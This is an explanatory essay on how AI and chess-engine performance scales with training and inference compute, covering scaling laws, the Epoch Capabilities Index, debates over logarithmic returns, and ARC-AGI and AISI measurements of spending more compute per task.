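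A buyer who only wants a program that beats every human may care about neither ratio. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. More strength is worth nothing to this buyer, because an engine rated 900 points above the champion would already be expected to score 99.4% against him, and another 200 rating points would add only 0.4 percentage points. For this buyer, the most efficient program is the one that beats every human on the least power.

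Between engines, those 200 points would turn an even match into a 76% score, and much smaller gains matter too. In 2025, the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, tested version 17.1 against its predecessor. It gained up to 20 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 53%, and won close to twice as many pairs of games as it lost. The expected score was still close to 50% because most pairs were tied. A developer trying to win an engine tournament would pay for that improvement, but someone playing chess on a phone would not notice it.

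### Deep Blue and modern engines

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Each chess chip used about one watt, but the whole machine drew 15 kilowatts, according to Kaushik Roy of Purdue University, cited in Malik (2018), *ai needs power lots of it*. Roy's figure for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is 300 kilowatts. By these figures, matching the best humans took about 20 times as much power at Go as at chess. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power.

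Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during its longer searches in the 1997 match. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) provides a modern comparison, Stockfish 14 on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-4770K processor, which Intel rates at 84 watts.

| | Deep Blue (1997) | Stockfish 14 on a desktop |
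|---|---|---|
| Power | 15,000 W (whole machine) | 84 W (processor only) |
| Positions per second | 126 million | 9.2 million |
| Time per move | about 180 s | about 4 s |
| Positions per move | 23 billion | 37 million |
| Energy per move | 2.7 million J | 340 J |
| Elo rating | about 2875 | 3745 |

The ratings are only roughly comparable. Deep Blue's rating comes from the six games it played against Kasparov, a match it won 3.5 to 2.5, and Hsu warned against taking the rating too seriously. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the first machine with a higher rating than any human to 2006. Stockfish's rating comes from fast games against other programs. But the 870-point gap is too large for these differences to explain.

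Stockfish used about 8,000 times less energy per move than Deep Blue because it examined about 600 times fewer positions and the desktop it ran on processed about 13 times as many positions per joule. The factor of 13 depends on what is counted, since it compares the whole Deep Blue machine with only the desktop's processor. Deep Blue's chess chips alone examined about 260,000 positions per joule, more than twice as many as the desktop. The work done per position also varies. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position. Most of the saving still comes from the smaller search, which is a software improvement.

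Software mattered even to Deep Blue, which lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996. Before the rematch, Campbell and colleagues more than doubled the number of chips, but they spent the vast majority of their time on its rules for evaluating positions.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how a modern engine would perform on old machines. He found that Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did it with a supercomputer. He estimated that the software progress was equivalent to two orders of magnitude more compute, or about ten years of hardware improvement. In a 2021 discussion, he attributed about 70% of the rating gains over the previous 25 years to software, give or take ten points.

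*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains that software's share of chess progress has no single value because programmers design each engine for the computers of its day. A new engine might beat an old one using 1% of the old hardware's computing power, which suggests that software improved 100-fold. But the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware's computing power to compete with the new one, which suggests a 10,000-fold improvement. The second figure includes the new engine's adaptation to larger machines. Christiano also warned that modern engines contain knowledge that large computers produced by playing huge numbers of games, and a count of the compute used during a match leaves out that earlier computation.

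Adaptation may also explain why the historical trend is so straight. According to Hippke, doubling the compute of a modern engine adds about 300 points on very slow hardware, about 70 at the speeds where people normally run it, and about 30 after roughly ten doublings. Thompson and colleagues' 242 points per tenfold increase equals 73 per doubling, close to Hippke's figure for normal speeds. Any one program has diminishing returns, but programmers kept replacing old programs with new ones that made better use of faster machines. A forecast based on running a single engine on ever larger computers would therefore have underestimated progress.

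## Language models trained on more compute

Chess programs can play one another, which provides a natural measure of their strength. Language models have no such contest, and the earliest studies of how they improve with scale measured how well they predict text. Prediction improves very regularly with compute, but the improvement is hard to translate into anything a user would notice.

### Prediction loss and scaling laws

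Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 100% would give a loss of zero. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that was not in the training data.

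*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, model size and the amount of training text. The exponent for compute was about −0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Because the curves were smooth, a developer could train a series of small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

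Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for a 2022 study and fitted a more detailed formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Earlier developers had made their models too big for their compute budgets. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed the company's older Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the training text.

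If the developer divides compute in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.154 (0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)). For Chinchilla, the formula gives a total loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. That corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the right token. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part by 30% but the total by only 4%, and the typical probability would rise to 15.5%. Halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute. The million-fold figure from 2020 is much larger because it applies to the whole loss and does not allow for a floor.

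Scaling laws of this kind still help developers plan pretraining. But prediction loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so researchers who study capability use the laws mainly as one step in arguments about test scores.

### From loss to test scores

Fogelson and colleagues provide such an argument, which turns the earlier example of a hundred-step question into a formula. It extends one that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023 about apparently sudden jumps in ability. Suppose the right answer to a question is *T* tokens long. A model with a loss of *L* per token produces each right token with probability e^(−*L*). If mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−*LT*). The scaling law says that *L* = *A* · *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute, so

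accuracy = exp(−*A* · *C*^(−α) · *T*)

Here *L* includes only the reducible loss, because a question with one right answer has little inherent unpredictability. In the next table, answers are 100 tokens long, the loss is 0.05 per token at the starting level of compute, and α = 0.154.

| Training compute | *L* × *T* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 30% |
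| 1 million | 0.60 | 55% |
| 100 million | 0.29 | 75% |
| 10 billion | 0.14 | 87% |

On a logarithmic compute axis, this is a lopsided S-shaped curve. It is steepest at an accuracy of 1/e, or 37%, where a tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 percentage points. The maximum slope depends only on α. Longer answers or a worse starting model shift the curve to the right without changing its shape.

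Measured slopes are similar. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems). Above 10²⁴ operations, each tenfold increase in training compute went with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond. Below that, most models did little better than guessing. On MATH Level 5 the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Some of the agreement is luck, because recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than older ones trained with similar compute.

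The formula does much worse at predicting how quickly models master a test. With α = 0.154, going from 10% to 90% takes about 500 million times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the effective compute of the largest training runs grows about 11-fold a year, from higher spending, better chips and better methods. At that pace the improvement would take eight years, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) report in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction. Most likely, reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning remove errors on test questions without making models much better at predicting ordinary text. The constant *A* must also be far smaller for test answers than for web pages, because at Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25 per token, a model would get a 100-token answer right about once in 50 billion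 attempts.

At high accuracy the error rate is approximately *LT*, so halving the errors means halving the loss, which takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy removes nine errors in ten and takes about three million times the compute. Engineers call this adding a "nine" of reliability. The number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so progress on this scale never slows down, although the percentage score barely moves.

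### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, generalized from this kind of curve in *Three Observations*, published in February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, and that the gains are continuous and predictable however much one spends. He also observed that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the economic and social value of intelligence grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises linearly. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

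The conclusion depends on how fast value grows with intelligence. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit multiplies the system's value by *m*. If *m* is 5, spending ten times as much brings five times the value, so value per dollar falls. If *m* is 20, value per dollar rises. If value grows super-exponentially, *m* keeps rising and must eventually exceed 10, after which ever larger investments pay. Altman gave no measurements of *m*, and it could well stay below 10 for longer than investors are willing to wait.

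Anyone can make intelligence equal the logarithm of resources by defining the scale that way, so we can test the claim only on a scale built without reference to compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has such a scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

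expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *d*)))

*θ* is the model's capability, *d* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *k* is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
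|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI has log-odds of 0.94, and dividing by the slope of 0.21 puts the model 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 150. A score of 59% on WeirdML has log-odds of 0.36, and dividing by the slope of 0.08 also gives 150. In practice, no one knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, and a model's results on different benchmarks imply different capabilities. The fitting program therefore searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale, so two models can be compared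 even if they have no test in common.

Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They estimated the uncertainty by changing one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method in November 2026. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), it did so because the new method justifies the uncertainty estimates better and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of these values and an interval containing the middle 90% of the range. The new method also lets some benchmarks be noisier than others.

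One side effect of the formula is that a score of 100% corresponds to infinite capability, so Epoch AI replaces anything above 99.9% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to how much the capability estimates depend on this choice. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it only 22 points above. Other benchmarks in the fit will bring such a model's estimate closer to a sensible value, but the strongest models are the most likely to have several perfect scores.

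Like Elo ratings, the index has no true zero. Its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI currently fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5's score 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark. On their scale GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97, which makes GPT-5's score 1.35 to 1.46 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. Comparisons of index points per dollar therefore depend on where zero is set, as comparisons of Elo points per watt do.

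Differences between index values are safer, but they depend on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape, apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. The differences also depend on which benchmarks are included. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) recalculated a similar scale without benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the distances between them changed enough to shift an estimate of price trends substantially.

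A single overall score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On an index made only from software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A buyer who wanted a model for programming and relied on the general index would have chosen the one with the lower software score.

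### Does the index rise with the logarithm of compute?

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale appears to grow linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This supports Altman, because they built the scale without information about compute. However, models that used more compute are usually newer, so the trend combines the effects of compute and better methods.

To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the paper looks at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. In each generation, Meta trained models of four sizes with the same methods. The average slope was 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.39 units for a tenfold increase. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so that step would have needed about 500 times the compute if methods had not improved. The estimate is rough because the slopes of the individual generations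 ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives a range of 190 to 6,300 times. Four models per generation are also too few to distinguish a logarithm from a very shallow power law.

The index assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve in capability. If scores on a typical benchmark also follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, then the capability calculated by the index must rise almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The index and the scaling-law argument therefore agree partly because both describe the same S-shaped test results.

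Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. The faster rise can still fit Altman's formula, since he counts inference compute among the resources, but a forecast that extended the 6-point trend would have missed more than half of the progress since September 2024.

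### Poor returns or good ones

In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord read the same curves the opposite way. Charts of AI progress usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, which turns steeply diminishing returns into a reassuring straight line. Each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute, and computer scientists normally take a need for exponentially more resources to get linear gains as a sign that a method is close to brute force. GPT-3 was a clear improvement on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and in most fields people would expect a larger improvement from 70 times the resources.

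Ord made a similar point about the 2020 scaling laws. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy desired. Counting only the reducible loss from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula lowers the power to about 6.5. That is still very high, since computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in methods they consider practical.

Defenders of scaling reply that the value of the result, the efficiency of the methods and the money available all grow too. Ord accepts much of this. Early models cost so little that developers could spend thousands of times more and still stay within a large company's budget. If a system could eventually do a large share of human work, even an extremely inefficient way of building it might be profitable. Revenue might also rise much faster than technical measures do, which would explain why a few firms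 invest as much as they can. These points don't make the curves less steep, but they show that profit per dollar can rise even as capability per dollar falls.

The main disagreement is about algorithms. Ord held that better methods divide the compute needed by a constant factor, about three a year on the estimate he used, without changing the exponential relationship. But Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 study, by several of the same researchers, which found that much algorithmic progress changes the exponent of the scaling law and so helps large training runs more than small ones. An exponent of 0.2 rather than 0.154 would cut the increase in compute needed to halve the error from 90-fold to 32-fold. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale, and assumed that they do not.

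### Fifty IQ points per tenfold increase

An informal 2026 estimate puts the gain from each tenfold increase in effective training compute at about 50 IQ points. AI systems typically go from failing a benchmark to nearly saturating it over about a tenfold increase in effective compute. In human testing, the chance of answering a particular question correctly typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If these two S-shaped curves describe the same process, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 50 points.

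By this estimate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more compute, which is probably beyond what hardware and better methods could deliver. The estimate ranges from 25 to 100 points for each tenfold increase in compute. In a project that tested models on unpublished IQ questions, the gain was smaller. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. The author regards this as a lower bound, because models have uneven skills and their weak skills lower the total score.

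Critics object that the curves have this shape because people design benchmarks to produce it. No one publishes a benchmark that existing models have saturated, and designers include questions of varied difficulty so that a test stays useful for a while. Progress on any fixed test also has to slow as the score nears the maximum. The curves would look much the same whether AI was advancing quickly or slowly.

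The curves for old and new benchmarks have similar widths on a logarithmic axis, whereas on an ordinary axis each new curve would be many times wider than the last. The logarithmic axis gives a simpler description, which is a reason to prefer it, but the number of IQ points per tenfold increase in compute still depends on how the benchmarks are designed. If designers included a wider range of questions and the typical benchmark took two orders of magnitude of compute to saturate, the same method would give 25 points per tenfold increase for the same models. IQ itself comes from ranking people against one another, and there is little reliable data above about 145, so the figure of 1,000 doesn't measure anything.

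### When a cheaper developer catches up

For many purposes, whether a developer with far less money can keep up matters more than how intelligence grows with compute. Fogelson and colleagues have a theorem about this, which assumes a measure of performance *P*(*C*) that never falls as compute rises. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *b* each year and the other's by a smaller factor *a*, which is above 1 because both benefit from better chips and methods.

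If *P* has an upper limit, the gap between the developers shrinks to zero in the long run, because both scores keep rising but cannot pass the limit, so they approach the same value. If *P* has no upper limit and behaves regularly at very high compute, the gap shrinks to zero only if *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The double logarithm appears because both developers' compute grows exponentially. The logarithms of their compute are *t* log *b* and *t* log *a* (plus a constant), and the gap between these grows every year. But their ratio approaches log *b* / log *a*, so after a second logarithm the difference approaches a constant. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, *a* is about 3.8 and *b* about 11.4, so that constant is about 0.6. Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log *C*, which rises by only 0.7 between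 10²⁵ and 10⁵⁰ operations.

The next table applies those growth rates to accuracy on the 100-token questions from the earlier example and, in the last column, to a scale that adds 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Both developers start at the same point, and the richer one triples its spending every year while the other keeps its spending constant.

| Years | Accuracy, richer developer | Accuracy, cheaper developer | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap on the logarithmic scale (points) |
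|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 46.5% | 16.8% | 29.7 | 24 |
| 10 | 88.9% | 52.8% | 36.1 | 48 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 7.5 | 95 |
| 30 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 1.0 | 143 |

The accuracy gap widens for about a decade before it closes, so a theorem about the long run is a poor guide to the next few years. The spending in the table is also impossible to sustain, because tripling a $100 million budget every year for 20 years would bring it to thousands of times the world's annual output. Once the richer developer's spending levels off, its compute becomes a fixed multiple of the other developer's. The gap on the logarithmic scale then stays constant, because having ten times the compute always adds the same 10 points.

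Which scale applies depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work at fixed intervals and wants each piece to be right. The share of correct pieces cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve her almost as well as the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can finish with tolerable reliability. Task length has no maximum, and he will always get more from the model with the most compute.

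Governments that restrict exports of AI chips face the same choice of scale. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, limits on compute only delay a rival whose chips and methods keep improving. If the danger can grow without limit, as with the number of targets an attacker can hit, restrictions can preserve a lasting advantage. Contests are harder to classify, because a contract that always goes to the best model rewards the leader however small its lead. The theorem does not cover such prizes, because they depend on the competitors' relative performance.

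## Spending more compute on each problem: OpenAI's o3 and later models

A trained model can also do better if it gets more compute for each question. OpenAI demonstrated this in December 2024, when it let the ARC Prize Foundation test an early version of its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on the benchmark.

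ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on the same 100 private puzzles:

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens used in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle (latest estimate) | $26 | $4,560 |

The higher setting used about 172 times the compute and roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, a gain of 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The lower setting earned about 150 times as many points per dollar. Each additional puzzle the higher setting solved cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

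OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. The results still show how extra compute affected one fixed system.

The costs are less certain than the scores because OpenAI never set a price for the version that ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize used another model's price instead, and twice changed which model it chose. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure for the lower setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop considered o1-pro a closer match because of how much compute it used per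 question.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $4,560 |

The system's points per dollar therefore fell tenfold and then rose more than sevenfold, although its answers and token count did not change.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two members of the public had solved every puzzle in it. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives estimated scores of 4% for o3 at its lower setting and 1% for o1-pro. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits entrants' compute, reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

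In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did far better for a few dollars. The model has several effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
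| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | none (timeouts) | |

On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort costs 71 cents more per puzzle and adds 9.5 points. Going from medium to high costs another 35 cents and adds 0.4 points. In its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize plots each model as a line across its effort settings and notes that the lines typically flatten.

Both benchmarks are now close to saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Small teams also score highly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the December 2026 competition results scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2.

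ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% for about $10,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score and total cost at every effort setting. In the standard setup, the model could keep only the notes it wrote for itself from one turn to the next. In a second setup, OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning.

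| Effort | Notes only | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Higher effort settings generally cost less here, probably because the cost of a game depends on the number of turns as well as the reasoning in each turn. A model that works out the rules sooner finishes sooner, so the effort setting is a poor guide to spending. Preserving the reasoning raised the score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort setting, and cut the cost by 34 to 60%.

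ARC Prize also calculated the cost of having people play the same games. It paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If we count only the electricity equivalent of the 20 watts that a brain uses, the cost is 0.067 cents per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so a comparison of people and machines on score per dollar depends almost entirely on which one is used.

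### Why returns are often logarithmic

A system can use extra compute to reason for longer within one attempt, or to make many attempts and choose among the answers. The extra compute for o3 went entirely into more attempts, since both compute settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 reached its final answer.

Suppose that a model has probability *p* of solving a question on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It then solves the question at least once in *k* attempts with probability

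1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a single question, this rises quickly and then levels off. But a benchmark contains questions of many difficulties. For example, it might have 100 questions, with 20 at each of five success probabilities: 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

| Attempts per question | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 93 |

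Each tenfold increase in attempts brings the next group of questions within reach, so the score rises by about 20 points until few questions are left. The score grows logarithmically because the questions vary widely in difficulty. If the model instead had a 10% chance on all 100 questions, ten attempts at each would solve about 65 of them and a hundred would solve practically all.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which METR quotes, reports this pattern in real models. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts often raised the share of problems solved at least once by about the same number of percentage points, over a 10,000-fold range. METR also cites results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs. AlphaCode solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. That is about 5 points per tenfold increase, close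 to o3's figure.

Retrying helps little on average because real questions differ so much in difficulty. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, measures the benefit of an attempt by how much it lowers the logarithm of the error rate. If all questions were equally hard, a second attempt would help as much as the first. In his data, it brought only 4 to 9% of the first attempt's benefit, because the model would fail again on most of the questions it had missed the first time.

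These calculations count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which makes sense only if something can recognise a right answer, such as the tests that come with a programming task. Otherwise, a common method is majority voting, in which the system gives the answer that came up most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With ten attempts and a reliable checker, it succeeds 97% of the time, but with voting, more attempts make it more likely to choose the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues found that with voting, or with models trained to score answers, accuracy stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

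Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. Jones found that in the board game Hex, ten times as much training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of 15. For language models, cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The replacement is only partial because scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every level of inference compute.

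### The AI Security Institute's experiments

McFadyen and colleagues measured these returns under controlled conditions. They tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if it kept submitting essentially the same answer. In half the attempts, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right.

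The table compares the average score at the largest budget that evaluators normally allow with the score at the new limit. The last column divides the gain by the number of orders of magnitude between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
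| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra compute added little on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but the TerminalBench budget rose by only 37%. If scores kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add almost as much as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving at the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from twelve problems and the gains varied widely between models.

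Performance also depends on how a model divides its budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The share rose by only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a short attempt may run out of tokens before making much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath as a result.

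On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit again raised the score by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. Even the 9-point gain is overstated for a user who cannot check answers, because it counts the best answer a model submitted at any time. Scoring only the first or last answer, as such a user would have to, lowered results on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

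Small token budgets can also lead evaluators to underestimate how fast AI is improving. AISI measured how long a cybersecurity task, in skilled human time, the best models could complete 80% of the time. The length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

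### Summarising a curve

A model's ability is therefore a curve of score against spending, and a published score is one point on it. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that evaluators should publish the whole curve. Buyers and forecasters usually want a single number, however, and METR's review describes the main ways to get one. These methods can rank the same two models differently.

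Suppose model A scores 40 points when it spends $1 on a task and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending, while model B starts at 20 points and gains 20. Their curves cross at $100, where both score 60.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 50 | 40 |
| Score at $1,000 | 70 | 80 |
| Cost of scoring 50 | $10 | $32 |
| Cost of scoring 70 | $1,000 | $316 |
| Points per tenfold increase | 10 | 20 |
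| Score net of cost, if a point is worth $1 | 42 | 30 |
| Score net of cost, if a point is worth $100 | 62 | 70 |

Evaluators usually compare models by their scores at a fixed level of spending. This works well if scores level off early, since any reasonable budget then gives nearly the same result, but it fails if scores keep rising, because the budget then determines which model ranks first. Some evaluators raise the budget until the score stops improving, but on some tasks no one has yet found that point.

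Spending at a fixed score measures how cheaply a model does something that other models can also do. Price series that track the falling cost of a given result use this measure, which is undefined for a model that can't reach the score at any price. The choice of target score matters in the example because the curves have different slopes. It wouldn't matter if each new model did everything its predecessor did for a tenth of the money.

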